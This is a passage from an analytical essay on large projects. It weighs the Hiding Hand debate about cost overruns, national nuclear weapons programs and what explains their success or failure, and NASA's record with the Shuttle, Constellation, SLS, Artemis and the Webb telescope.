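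Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, examined each of the 327 projects with figures for both cost and benefit. Relative to forecast, benefits did better than costs in 22 percent of the projects and worse in 78 percent (Flyvbjerg's own paper gives 80). They called the more common pattern, in which planners are too optimistic about both costs and benefits, the Malevolent Hiding Hand. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, had earlier written an admiring foreword to Hirschman's book.

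They acknowledged exceptions. The light railway from Karlsruhe to Bretten in Germany cost 78 percent more than planned, but its benefits were 158 percent above forecast, so its benefit-cost ratio was about 45 percent higher than forecast (2.58 / 1.78). Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost 45 percent more than planned, but its benefits were 90 percent above forecast, so its ratio was about 31 percent higher.

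The test is stricter than Hirschman's argument requires. Suppose planners expect a project to cost 100 and bring benefits of 150, but it costs 140. It passes only if its benefits exceed 210, although benefits of 190 would preserve the planned gain of 50, and anything above 140 would make the project worth having. The test can also be too lenient, because a project that comes in under budget with exactly the forecast benefits passes even though nobody underestimated its difficulty. The 78 percent is the share of projects that did worse than their sponsors promised, and some of those were still worth building.

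### What Hirschman claimed

Three scholars defended Hirschman in 2018, including Philipp Lepenies and Graham Room. Lepenies (2018) argued that the Hiding Hand describes an unconscious predisposition of project managers, and that a large statistical sample is the wrong tool for judging such qualitative work. Room granted that Hirschman had too little evidence but objected to treating the theory as a hypothesis to be tested on big datasets. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, answered that Hirschman had invited the test by writing that people "typically" take on new tasks because the tasks look easier than they are.

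That sentence describes how people start projects and does not claim that most projects end well. In the magazine version of the chapter, Hirschman wrote "apt to" instead of "typically" and said that people who attack unexpected difficulties "sometimes even succeed". He warned that one has to be rather lucky, and that understating costs while exaggerating benefits had often led to disaster. Lepenies and Room are therefore partly right, because Flyvbjerg refuted a stronger claim than the one in the text. Still, Hirschman did present the idea as a possible "general principle of action", and nobody should launch a program expecting a rescue that comes in perhaps a fifth of cases.

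Hirschman's evidence suffered from survivorship bias. Flyvbjerg draws on a biography of Hirschman by the historian Jeremy Adelman, who went through the field notes and found that many managers had told Hirschman their projects had failed. When a colleague pointed out that he had covered only cases in which planners underestimated both the difficulties and their ability to solve them, Hirschman privately agreed that he had wanted to emphasize unexpected successes, but he did not tell his readers. Even the Karnaphuli mill later failed, and Lavagnon Ika, one of Hirschman's defenders, called it "a disastrous development failure".

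### Benefits that arrive later

Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, accused Flyvbjerg of attacking a straw man, arguing that his test left out the difficulties and problem-solving at the center of Hirschman's account. Flyvbjerg replied that both show up in the final figures, because a manager who finds a cheaper method lowers the cost and one who attracts more users raises the benefits. This is a good answer for a project's direct effects, but not for what people learn on one project and use on another. Hirschman's irrigation project in Peru ran very late, but the delay led officials to try small family farms there and gave administrators experience they could use elsewhere.

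Flyvbjerg doubts that such effects are large enough to matter. He cites a review by the transport economist Roger Vickerman, who found that wider benefits, where they exist, typically add 10 to 20 percent. Among the 327 projects, average costs were 53 percent above forecast and average benefits 11 percent below. Adding 20 percent would raise the benefits to about 7 percent above forecast, still far short of the cost overrun. Vickerman's evidence comes from transport, so we can infer little from it about research programs.

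Ika's study of 161 World Bank projects, which relied on supervisors' ratings, found the Hiding Hand about four times as common as its opposite. His rating scale was lopsided, but random scoring on it would favor the Hiding Hand by only 4 to 3, so the scale explains little of the result. The more serious problem is that the ratings depended on the supervisors' memories.

The best evidence for Hirschman's side comes from *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023). It studied 43 dams completed between 1977 and 2015 and estimated benefits over a 40-year life instead of the first year, valuing the electricity at what it would have cost to generate from fossil fuels. On average, costs were 52 percent above forecast and benefits were 89 percent above. Of the 23 dams with cost overruns above 10 percent, 14 were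 still worth more than they cost.

| Test | Projects | Measure of benefits | Fits the Hiding Hand | Fits the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg and Sunstein | 327 | First-year use against forecast | 22% | 78% |
| Ika | 161 | Supervisors' ratings | 13% | 3% |
| Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins | 43 | Value over the project's life | 33% | 21% |

The objection to first-year benefits still holds, at least for dams. But Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins credit the gains to project managers' ingenuity, which they did not observe. A dam becomes more valuable whenever fuel gets more expensive, regardless of how inventive its managers are. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins also warn that the World Bank appraises projects more carefully than most funders, so a typical dam may do worse.

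The Hiding Hand is also a weak argument for tolerating bad forecasts, because an accurate forecast of both costs and benefits would have shown that the 14 successful dams were worth building. Ignorance of the difficulties helps only when the alternative is a forecast that includes them but leaves out people's ability to solve them. Planners can avoid that error by looking at the final results of similar projects, which already reflect the solutions people found along the way.

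### Whether accurate estimates would have stopped the bomb or the Moon landing

Apollo came close to being an experiment on this question. Eisenhower's cabinet balked at a cost estimate whose low end proved almost exactly right. Less than six months later, Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing despite a similar warning from Webb about the cost. A roughly accurate price was enough to stop Apollo in a calm period but not in the emergency that followed Gagarin's flight and the Bay of Pigs, so Apollo went ahead without the help of a low estimate.

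The Manhattan Project is a less clear case. Bush's estimate was far too low, but Roosevelt would probably have paid the full price. An accurate forecast of the date might have threatened the project more than an accurate forecast of the cost. If officials had known that the bomb would arrive after Germany's surrender, and that Germany was not building one, some would surely have wanted the money and materials for other weapons. But this was ignorance about the enemy, while Hirschman was writing about ignorance of how difficult the work would be.

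The last step of Hirschman's argument does fit the bomb. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from the reactors would go off too early in the gun-like design they had planned for it. They reorganized the laboratory around implosion, a much harder design that squeezes the plutonium with explosives, and it worked in the first test. When they found the problem, the Army had already committed to the enormous plutonium plants at Hanford, which was a strong reason to keep trying. Knowing about the problem earlier would probably not have stopped the whole project, though, because the uranium bomb did not need implosion.

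Hirschman thought that rich countries, where invention is routine, had less need to hide difficulties than poor ones. He also described how promoters made new ventures look safe by presenting them as copies of a famous success, which he called "pseudo-imitation". After the Second World War, they promoted river schemes in Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Iran and India as replicas of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American agency that dammed and developed the Tennessee River. Hirschman worried that planners would keep doing this after they no longer needed the encouragement. Calling an AGI program a new Manhattan Project is similar, because the name makes an open research problem sound like a method that has already worked.

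### Whether one success can pay for many failures

Even if most overoptimistic programs fail, the few that succeed might be worth enough to cover the losses. If every program costs C and a share p of them succeed, the successes must be worth at least C/p each, on average, for the group to break even. At a 20 percent success rate, that is five times the cost of one program.

Flyvbjerg considered this possibility. Among the 327 projects with both figures, he compared the effects of the minority that fit the Hiding Hand with those of the majority that didn't, and found the majority's effects larger. But he used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the values and ignores how far apart they are, so it can't detect the rare, enormous success that a defender of crash programs has in mind. If nine successes gained $1 million each, a tenth gained $1 billion, and 40 failures lost $2 million each, the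 gains would total $1,009 million and the losses $80 million. The test would still find the losses significantly larger, because nine of the ten gains rank below every loss.

Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins calculated that the 14 dams that overran and still paid off gained $11.3 billion in 2016 prices, while the nine that overran and failed lost $2.3 billion. This supports tolerating some overruns, but about three quarters of the 43 dams were worth building, so the overall gain did not depend on a rare success making up for many failures. Public works also have a limited upside, since a bridge cannot carry a hundred times its forecast traffic, whereas a research program might produce something worth hundreds of times its cost. The record of public works therefore doesn't settle whether underestimating difficulty helps research.

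Anyone who argues from a rare success must also value it by what it added. If another country would have built an atomic bomb a few years later, the Manhattan Project's contribution was that the bomb came sooner and the United States had it first, which is worth less than the invention itself.

The argument also favors many programs over one. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of success, a government that funds 20 of them has about a 99 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 20 percent if it puts everything into a single national AGI project. This holds even if the expected return is the same.

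A government with many programs can spend less per success by canceling failures early. At a 20 percent success rate, there are four failures for every success. If the government cancels each failure after spending a quarter of its budget, a success needs to be worth only twice the cost of a program to break even, rather than the five times needed if every failure is funded in full. But Hirschman's argument depends on planners being too committed to quit. A government that cancels programs at the first serious difficulty will also cancel some that ingenuity would have saved.

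## Other countries' nuclear weapons programs

Many governments besides the American one have tried to build an atomic bomb, so we can compare how different states pursued the same goal. Political scientists have tried to list every attempt, including the failures. For this one goal, their lists are a rough equivalent of Wald's count of the aircraft that took off.

### Seventeen projects

In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Sonali Singh and Christopher Way compiled one of the standard lists of nuclear weapons programs, dividing the path to the bomb into three stages: exploring the idea, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), made a few changes to their list and kept only the states that had decided to pursue a bomb. He counted the years from that decision to the first successful test, or to the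 day the state put working weapons into service without a test. For states that never got a bomb, he counted the years until they gave up.

| Start | State | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | United States | Bomb | 3 |
| 1945 | Soviet Union | Bomb | 4 |
| 1946 | United Kingdom | Bomb | 6 |
| 1954 | France | Bomb | 6 |
| 1955 | China | Bomb | 9 |
| 1958 | Israel | Bomb | 15 |
| 1964 | India | Bomb | 10 |
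| 1970 | Libya | Abandoned | 33 |
| 1970 | South Korea | Abandoned | 8 |
| 1972 | Pakistan | Bomb | 18 |
| 1974 | South Africa | Bomb | 5 |
| 1974 | Yugoslavia | Abandoned | 13 |
| 1978 | Brazil | Abandoned | 12 |
| 1980 | North Korea | Bomb | 29 |
| 1982 | Iraq | Abandoned | 9 |
| 1985 | Iran | Undecided in 2012 | 26 |
| 2001 | Syria | Abandoned | 6 |

All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking an average of between seven and eight years. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, three succeeded, six ended without a bomb, and Iran's was still under way when Hymans wrote. The three later successes took 17 years on average, ranging from five years in South Africa to 29 in North Korea.

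Experts overestimated how easily other countries would build nuclear weapons. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to make nuclear bombs. In the 1990s most official American and Israeli estimates were that Iran would acquire a bomb by 2000, as Hymans (2012) recounts in *Botching the Bomb*. Officials then moved the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015.

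### What counts as an attempt

The success rate depends on how serious an effort must be to count. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 states had at least explored a weapons program, 17 had launched one (another summary of the paper gives 16) and 10 had acquired deliverable weapons. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, date a program from the year a country's highest decision-maker authorized it or, for secretive states, the year nuclear activity visibly increased. They count 21 states with programs, 10 of which have since built a bomb.

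| What counts as an attempt | States | Acquired a bomb | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the option (Bleek) | 31 | 10 | 32% |
| A program authorized by the top leader (Jo and Gartzke) | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Launching a program (Bleek) | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| A dedicated project with a known outcome (Hymans) | 16 | 10 | 63% |

The number of successes is the same throughout, because there is little dispute about which countries have the bomb. The disagreement is about failures, and an effort that ends early leaves little evidence that it was serious. Singh and Way listed Yugoslavia as only exploring nuclear weapons, although President Tito ordered a weapons project in 1974. Hymans thinks they downgraded it because the project came to nothing, which would be survivorship bias inside the dataset. He reclassified Yugoslavia as a real attempt. He also removed Argentina, which they had counted as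 a pursuer, because his own research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project.

The contrast between early and late programs is much weaker on Jo and Gartzke's list. They include wartime Germany and Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and an early Yugoslav program, all of which began before 1970 and produced no bomb. By their dates, 7 of the 12 early programs succeeded, as did 3 of the 8 later ones whose outcome is known. If success had nothing to do with the starting date, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. Hymans says that other lists of dedicated projects show the same trend as his. Jo and Gartzke's list points the same way, but it is weak evidence for the trend on its own.

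The finding that later successful programs took longer is more robust. Jo and Gartzke's start and acquisition dates, with 2009 for North Korea, give an average of about 10 years for the seven early successes and about 17 for the three later ones. The dates of individual programs vary a great deal between sources, however. Jo and Gartzke date the start of the Soviet program to 1943, two years earlier than Hymans does, and India's first usable weapon to 1988, 14 years after its first test. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complained that researchers seldom check whether their findings still hold with different dates.

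The definition of success also matters. In *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?* (2010), Hymans observed that analysts had traditionally dated a state's nuclear status from its first nuclear test, but increasingly dated it from when the state had enough material for a bomb. American intelligence agencies applied the second standard to North Korea and concluded that it had one or two weapons by the 1990s. North Korea's first test, in 2006, essentially fizzled, so Hymans dates its success to 2009, more than a decade after the agencies did.

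### Interference by politicians

Hymans blames bad management for the slowdown. A bomb project needs large numbers of scientists and engineers to work carefully and cooperatively for years, and he argues that they do so only if their superiors respect them as professionals. In his account, good managers give them ample resources, let them decide how to do the work, and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Bad managers motivate them through greed and fear and overrule them on technical questions.

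He argues that the quality of a program's management depends on the quality of the state. Some states run on rules and professional civil servants, which limits how much a ruler can meddle. In others, power depends on personal loyalty to the ruler, so officials learn to avoid attention and blame one another. Most states that sought the bomb after the mid-1960s were developing countries closer to the second type, which would explain why programs slowed down even as the technology spread.

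*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) contains three reviews of Hymans's book and his reply. One of the reviewers, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, identified ten states on Hymans's list that score low on a rough index of government capacity. Excluding Iran, four of the other nine built a bomb, compared with six of the seven remaining states on the list. Fuhrmann also regards the Soviet Union as a personalized state, and moving it to the low-scoring group changes the success rates to five of ten and five of six. The pattern supports Hymans, but it rests on only 16 cases. Weak governments also tend to have weak industries, so the index can't show that management was the cause.

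Hymans puts little weight on the index and prefers to judge each state's institutions from specialists' accounts, which is more accurate but hard for others to repeat. Knowing that a program failed may also make it easy to find fault with its management. India and Yugoslavia score about the same on the index, for example, but Hymans classes India, which succeeded, as a rare developing country with strong rule-bound institutions.

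### Germany, 1939–1945

German officials recruited scientists to work on a bomb in 1939, three years before the US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project. Germany was arguably ahead at the time, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission at the end of 1938. But Nazi persecution had driven many of its best physicists abroad, and some later worked on the American bomb.

German nuclear research groups competed for the same scarce materials, and no strong central organization set priorities among them. In 1942 the Army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and returned the work to civilian control. Small-scale research continued until the surrender but never came close to producing a weapon. The Army's judgment was reasonable, since even the far larger American effort didn't produce a bomb before Germany surrendered.

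Jo and Gartzke count Germany as having a full nuclear weapons program from 1941, while Hymans puts it among the states that made only a tentative start. The German case is poor evidence about how crash programs fare, because Germany never really ran one.

### Iraq, 1982–1991

Around 1980, in one of his periodic purges, Saddam Hussein dismissed and jailed a number of Iraq's nuclear officials and scientists and put the leading one, Jafar Dhia Jafar, under house arrest. After Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in June 1981, Saddam released Jafar and put him back in charge, and a dedicated weapons project began. According to Hymans, the project went well for a time because the attack had stirred the scientists' national pride.

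Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, then took control of Iraq's nuclear weapons program. He set impossible deadlines, made teams compete by doing the same work and demanded abrupt changes of technical direction. In 1987 he asked the engineer Mahdi Obeidi how long a key machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one year. Kamel gave him 45 days, and in the rush an expensive part cracked on its first test.

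After invading Kuwait in 1990, Saddam ordered a last-ditch crash program to make a single bomb from fuel Iraq already had, which also stalled. When the Gulf War ended the project in 1991, Iraq had spent about $1 billion over ten years without making any weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors later found large, well-equipped secret facilities. Many analysts took them as proof that Iraq had been months from a bomb, but Hymans thinks that by then its exhausted and divided workforce could not have used them.

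The sharpest objection in the roundtable came from Gaurav Kampani, then a doctoral student at Cornell, who pointed out that Saddam mostly left Iraq's nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. He attributed this partly to Jafar, who insisted on an unproven technical approach and kept his teams from sharing information, and partly to Iraq's shortage of skilled people and industry. He also asked why the same regime managed to build missiles and chemical weapons. Hymans replied that interference became suffocating only under Kamel. That is consistent with his book, but it doesn't explain the six slow years before Kamel took over. Restricting information can't fully explain them either, because the Manhattan Project also restricted it.

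### Libya, 1970–2003

Libya's program lasted longer than any other on Hymans's list and achieved almost nothing. Muammar Gaddafi had oil money and a willing supplier in A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology on the black market. Libya bought all the items Khan offered but, in the words of an American government report, could not "put them together and make them work". After Gaddafi renounced the program in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

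The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who compared the Iraqi and Libyan programs in her book *Unclear Physics*, gives an explanation close to Hymans's. In War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, she argues that dictators like these two deliberately weaken the state's formal institutions so that rivals cannot use them to gain power. This helps the dictators stay in office but leaves them unable to set up and manage a complicated technical program. She describes both regimes as chaotic inside, however efficient they looked from abroad. On this view, even a wiser Saddam could not have corrected the mismanagement, because competent institutions would have threatened his rule.

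### The Soviet Union, 1943–1949

The Soviet program is the hardest for Hymans to explain. Stalin's government authorized a small effort in February 1943 and turned it into a crash program in August 1945, after Hiroshima. Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief, in charge. Beria was at least as frightening as Kamel, and his subordinates had every reason to fear for their lives, but the program tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the crash program began.

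Hymans explains the Soviet program's success by citing the historian David Holloway, who found that the physicists kept much of their autonomy under Beria. Igor Kurchatov, a physicist, directed the scientific work. Hymans adds that the Soviet state, despite its terror, had a functioning bureaucracy that was good at large scientific projects. Similarly, he argues that China's program did well when party administrators and a skillful general, Nie Rongzhen, shielded the scientists from Mao Zedong, and badly when Mao prevailed. Fuhrmann accepts that the scientists' autonomy mattered in both countries but sees little sign that it came from the type of state. Hymans concedes that exceptional people can overcome bad institutions, which makes his theory more plausible but harder to refute.

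Espionage also helped the Soviet program. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and other spies passed on so much detail that the first Soviet bomb copied an American design. Soviet scientists had a better design of their own but did not test it until 1951. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved a year or two, so without it the program would still have taken only five or six years from 1945.

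The stolen documents also let Beria check what his scientists told him against papers from a project that was known to have worked. Kampani points out that in secret programs, political leaders cannot judge the scientific work themselves, and secrecy keeps out the independent experts who could judge it for them. Argentina's president, Juan Perón, had this problem in 1951, when he wrongly announced that the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter had achieved controlled fusion for him.

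### Rival explanations

Management is only one possible reason for the later failures. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promised not to build nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970, the year at which Hymans divides his list. He replies that its export controls became formidable only in the 1990s, about 20 years after the slowdown began. But other countries could apply pressure without those controls. Taiwan promised in 1976 to give up the facilities it needed for a bomb, and South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 after the United States guaranteed its protection. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) argues that civilian nuclear programs make a weapons program easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. So outside pressure probably explains more of the 1970s record than Hymans allows.

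Foreign help can shorten a program. The United Kingdom had worked on the American bomb, and Soviet advisers helped China until the two countries fell out. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) treats such sensitive assistance as a cause of the spread of nuclear weapons. Libya had generous help and still failed, which fits Hymans's claim that aid is worth much less to a badly run program. Hymans also thinks help can backfire, as in Yugoslavia, where training abroad gave scientists a way to emigrate. Fuhrmann doubts that this happened often.

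The evidence on whether military attacks stop nuclear programs is mixed. According to Hymans, Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq turned Saddam's vague ambitions into a dedicated project. Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor site seems to have ended Syria's program, or at least set it back badly. In 1991 American bombs mostly missed Iraq's nuclear sites, but Iraq's defeat let in inspectors, who dismantled the program. Hymans believes it had already collapsed from within, though nobody can know whether it would have recovered.

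Finally, some governments gave up the bomb because they no longer needed one, and it would be misleading to call their projects failures. Among Hymans's six abandoned projects, South Korea's and Brazil's fit this description best. Brazil and Argentina ended their rivalry and renounced nuclear weapons together in 1990. Excluding South Korea and Brazil, three of the seven later projects with a known outcome succeeded, or 43 percent instead of 33. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them.

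Hymans warns that leaders often lose interest because a program is going badly, so a decision to stop may itself be a sign of failure. He also notes that France tested a bomb in under six years although several of its prime ministers would rather have forgotten the project. Both arguments are fair, but neither shows how far South Korea or Brazil would have got. The two countries still belong among the attempts used to estimate a new program's chance of reaching its goal, because a change of government or an easing of international tensions could end that program too.

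### What this means for the Manhattan Project as a model

Every country that started a program after August 1945 knew that a bomb could be built, which the Americans had not known when they started. The United States published an official account of its project within days of using the bomb. Most states that tried after 1970 had also run a research reactor for years. In an interview with Keck (2012), *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, Hymans called it striking that a technology of the 1940s still defeated so many governments. Despite these advantages, none of the 16 later projects on his list was faster than the American one, and only those of the Soviet Union and South Africa took no more than two years longer.

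Levin and Maas's yardstick of three and a half years is therefore at the short extreme of the distribution. The ten successful projects on Hymans's list took a median of seven and a half years and a mean of ten and a half, and these figures exclude the states that never succeeded.

Iraq is the most useful case for deciding which features of the Manhattan Project to copy. Its program had a clear goal, the ruler's backing, a forceful director with tight deadlines and, for most of the 1980s, a war with a dangerous neighbor. People admire roughly the same features in the American program, but in Iraq the director and his deadlines seriously damaged the program. Iraq is less informative about money, since it spent $1 billion, about a tenth of the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost. Libya and Iraq suggest that buying equipment is easier than the rest of the work.

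Nearly all these programs were repeating something already done, which also limits the comparison. Only the wartime ones faced the Americans' uncertainty about whether a bomb was possible. Jo and Gartzke list five wartime programs, those of the United Kingdom, Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan. Only the American program produced a bomb before the war ended. This doesn't mean that the American chance of success was one in five, since Britain merged its effort into the American one and the other three spent far less during the war. But in 1942 several governments had looked at much the same physics, and most decided, or were forced to accept, that a bomb would have to wait.

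## NASA's large programs after Apollo

The nuclear programs were run by different states pursuing the same goal. NASA has run a series of large programs since the last Moon landing in 1972, with many of the same centers and contractors, so its record shows how one agency performed on different projects. If Apollo succeeded mainly because of how NASA worked, the later programs should have gone well too.

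### The Space Shuttle

NASA asked companies for proposals for a reusable spaceship in 1968, before the first Apollo Moon landing. By 1971 its budget was shrinking, and President Nixon's budget office would not fund the Shuttle just because it was NASA's next project, so NASA had to argue that it would save money. The consultancy Mathematica compared the Shuttle's development cost with the savings from cheaper launches, and the result depended on how often the Shuttle flew. Suppose each flight saved $20 million compared with an ordinary rocket. Recovering a development cost of $5.15 billion would then take about 260 flights, ignoring interest. That would take five and a half years at 48 flights a year, or 57 years at 4.5 flights a year.

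According to the blog post *NASA's Space Shuttle* (2016), NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, told Congress in 1972 that developing the Shuttle would cost $5.15 billion and each flight $10.5 million. The policy analyst Roger Pielke Jr. told Michigan Public (2011) that NASA was talking about 48 flights a year at around $15 million each. To limit development costs, NASA gave up a fully reusable design and chose a disposable fuel tank and boosters that crews had to recover from the sea and rebuild, which made each flight more expensive.

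The Shuttle first flew in April 1981, about three years late. Over the next 30 years it made 135 flights, fewer than NASA had expected it to make in three years. *Total Cost of NASA's Space Shuttle Program* gives an estimate by Pielke and Radford Byerly of $196.5 billion for the whole program, or about $1.5 billion a flight. According to the Taipei Times (2011), that was $3 billion more than the combined cost of the Moon program, the atomic bomb and the Panama Canal.

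Comparing the forecast of $10.5 million per flight with the average of $1.5 billion exaggerates the gap. The forecast was in 1972 prices and covered only the extra cost of one more flight, while the average includes development and the years when nothing flew. A fairer comparison uses figures from *Space Shuttle Costs* (Pielke, 2011), which reports an annual cost of about $4.7 billion during a period when the Shuttle averaged 4.7 flights a year. If NASA could somehow have flown 48 times a year on the same money, each flight would have cost about $98 million, roughly twice the 1972 forecast after inflation. Most of the gap therefore came from the low number of flights.

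About 20 years into the Space Shuttle program, Pielke and Byerly found it slightly over budget and "severely short in capability". The Shuttle would therefore look fairly good in a database of cost overruns, although it flew about a tenth as often as NASA had forecast.

Fourteen astronauts died in two space shuttle accidents. Challenger broke apart during launch in 1986 and Columbia during its return in 2003, so about 1 flight in 68 ended in the loss of the shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. After Challenger, the government moved commercial and most military satellites back to ordinary rockets, and NASA lost many of the customers it had counted on.

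### Constellation

In 2004 President George W. Bush told NASA to retire the Shuttle and return to the Moon by 2020. The resulting program, Constellation, was to include a crew rocket called Ares I, a much larger cargo rocket, a capsule called Orion and a lander. Michael Griffin, then NASA's administrator, described the plan as "Apollo on steroids".

In 2009 a committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, reviewed the program for the Obama administration. It expected Ares I to carry its first crew no earlier than 2017, two years later than NASA planned and after the space station it was supposed to serve was due to be retired. On the existing budget, the cargo rocket would not be ready until the late 2020s, and there would be no money for a lander until well into the 2030s, if ever. The committee thought meaningful exploration would need about $3 billion more a year.

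The administration canceled Constellation in 2010 after one test flight of a partial Ares I. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Booster and Engine Contracts* (2023), the safety panel that advises NASA also blamed the failure on the plan to transfer the Shuttle's budget and workforce to the new program. The panel considered the plan unrealistic and thought the attempt had raised costs and slowed the work. NASA spent about $4 billion on Constellation's boosters and engines alone.

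### The Space Launch System and Orion

In 2010 Congress kept Orion and ordered a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS). The law required NASA to use existing Shuttle and Constellation contracts and to have the rocket working by the end of 2016. In 2014 NASA committed to a launch by November 2018, and in 2020 it moved the date to November 2021. The rocket first flew, without a crew, in November 2022, almost six years after Congress's deadline.

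The NASA Office of Inspector General found that updating old Shuttle parts and fitting them to new systems was much harder than planned, though Congress and NASA had expected the parts to save time and money. Four contracts for boosters and engines grew from $7 billion over 14 years to at least $13.1 billion over nearly 25. Some of that growth paid for extra work, including 18 more engines, rather than overruns. NASA also gave a "very good" rating to one contractor that had finished 5 of the 16 engines in its contract.

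The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of the Artemis Missions* (2021) put the cost of one launch of SLS and Orion at $4.1 billion:

| Part | Cost per launch |
|---|---|
| SLS rocket, used once | $2.2 billion |
| Orion capsule | $1.0 billion |
| Ground systems | $0.57 billion |
| Europe's service module | $0.3 billion |

The inspectors later raised the total to $4.2 billion. Unlike the Shuttle's $1.5 billion, that figure excludes development costs, which George Scott put at $42 billion in testimony to Congress for the inspector general's office. Spreading those costs over the first four launches would add $10.5 billion to each.

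### Artemis in late 2026

Artemis is NASA's effort to land people on the Moon with the SLS rocket and the Orion capsule. NASA calls it a campaign, not a program, so agency rules don't require a total cost estimate, and without one nobody can calculate an overrun. NASA's Office of Inspector General added up the costs of the parts and projected a total of $93 billion for 2012 to 2025.

In March 2019 NASA moved its planned Moon landing forward from 2028 to 2024. The first crew flew around the Moon in April 2026, on a mission scheduled for late 2023. The next flight, Artemis III, was to be the landing, but NASA has turned it into a test in Earth orbit, where astronauts will practice docking with landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. According to Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026), it is due in summer 2027, and the landing will follow on Artemis IV in 2028, the year planned before the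 2019 change, though outside experts doubt that date.

NASA has also dropped a more powerful upper stage for SLS and a second launch platform. Workers had already assembled much of the platform, but it was still years from ready, according to the Russian trade report *NASA отказалось от второй стартовой платформы SLS* (2026). NASA's contracts for canceled Artemis hardware had reached $5.9 billion (Dinner, 2026, *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*).

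In November 2026 the White House asked Congress to raise the year's Artemis budget from $7.8 billion to $9.8 billion, according to *NASA soll 2 Milliarden US-Dollar mehr für Artemis-Mondprogramm bekommen*, HeadTopics' copy of a German news report. It also reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, had written in an internal memo that Artemis III was about three months behind schedule.

### The James Webb Space Telescope

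The Webb telescope went further over budget than SLS's booster and engine contracts but still did what NASA wanted. Plans in the 1990s put its cost at around $1 billion or less and its launch in 2007. In 2010 an independent panel blamed its problems on poor budgeting and management, not the technology. In 2011 members of the House tried to cancel it, and NASA reset the plan to $8.8 billion and a launch in October 2018. Webb launched in December 2021 at a cost of about $9.7 billion.

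Flyvbjerg's figure of 450 percent over budget for the James Webb Space Telescope uses an early baseline. Measured from the 2011 plan, the telescope ran about 10 percent over budget and launched about three years late.

Part of the delay late in Webb's development came from caution. Nobody could repair the telescope a million miles from Earth, so when tests in 2018 revealed loose fasteners and tears in its sunshield, NASA postponed the launch to deal with them. Unlike Apollo's managers, who had a deadline to meet, Webb's could delay the launch to protect the telescope.

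### What changed after Apollo

The usual explanation for the difference, that NASA lost its rival and its deadline, holds for the Shuttle and Webb. But SLS had a deadline set by law and Artemis had one set by the White House, and NASA missed both. NASA also lacked the money to match the 2024 Artemis date. For fiscal year 2021, it received $2.5 billion less than it had requested for the lander.

Artemis now also has a rival in China. In the interview *'I think we will prevail'*, Isaacman calls the competition "a real space race" and expects China to land on the Moon by the end of 2029. The response so far is a request for a quarter more money, whereas NASA's budget grew about fivefold between 1961 and 1964. A rival seems to help a program only if the government is frightened enough to pay for it, as it was in 1961 after Gagarin's flight and the Bay of Pigs.

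Lower funding explains much of NASA's record after Apollo. NASA took about 4 percent of federal spending in the mid-1960s and takes less than half a percent today. Artemis has received roughly a third of Apollo's annual funding, after inflation. Constellation fits this explanation best, since Augustine's committee found that its budget could not pay for its plan. The Shuttle fits it partly, because its tight development budget led to a design that was costly to fly. A low budget also means fewer launches, so each one carries more of the fixed costs. Launching SLS twice a year would halve the ground cost per launch, but each launch would still use up a $2.2 billion rocket.

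Politics shaped SLS more directly. Congress required NASA to use the old contracts where practicable, which protected existing suppliers and jobs. NASA then kept its contractors without competition, mostly under contracts that reimbursed their costs. Isaacman later promised to stop accommodating "the lobby of suppliers" and to stop creating programs "in the hopes of making everyone happy" (Cowing, 2026, *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*).

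But Apollo spread money around too. NASA built its astronaut center in Houston, whose congressman chaired the House subcommittee that controlled its budget. The difference is probably the order in which decisions were made. In 1961 the government chose the goal, NASA chose the machines, and the jobs followed. In 2010 Congress specified much of the machinery before NASA had a firm destination, and the goal of a Moon landing came later. Congress had a respectable reason besides protecting jobs, since studies at the time also found, wrongly, that reusing Shuttle parts would be cheaper.

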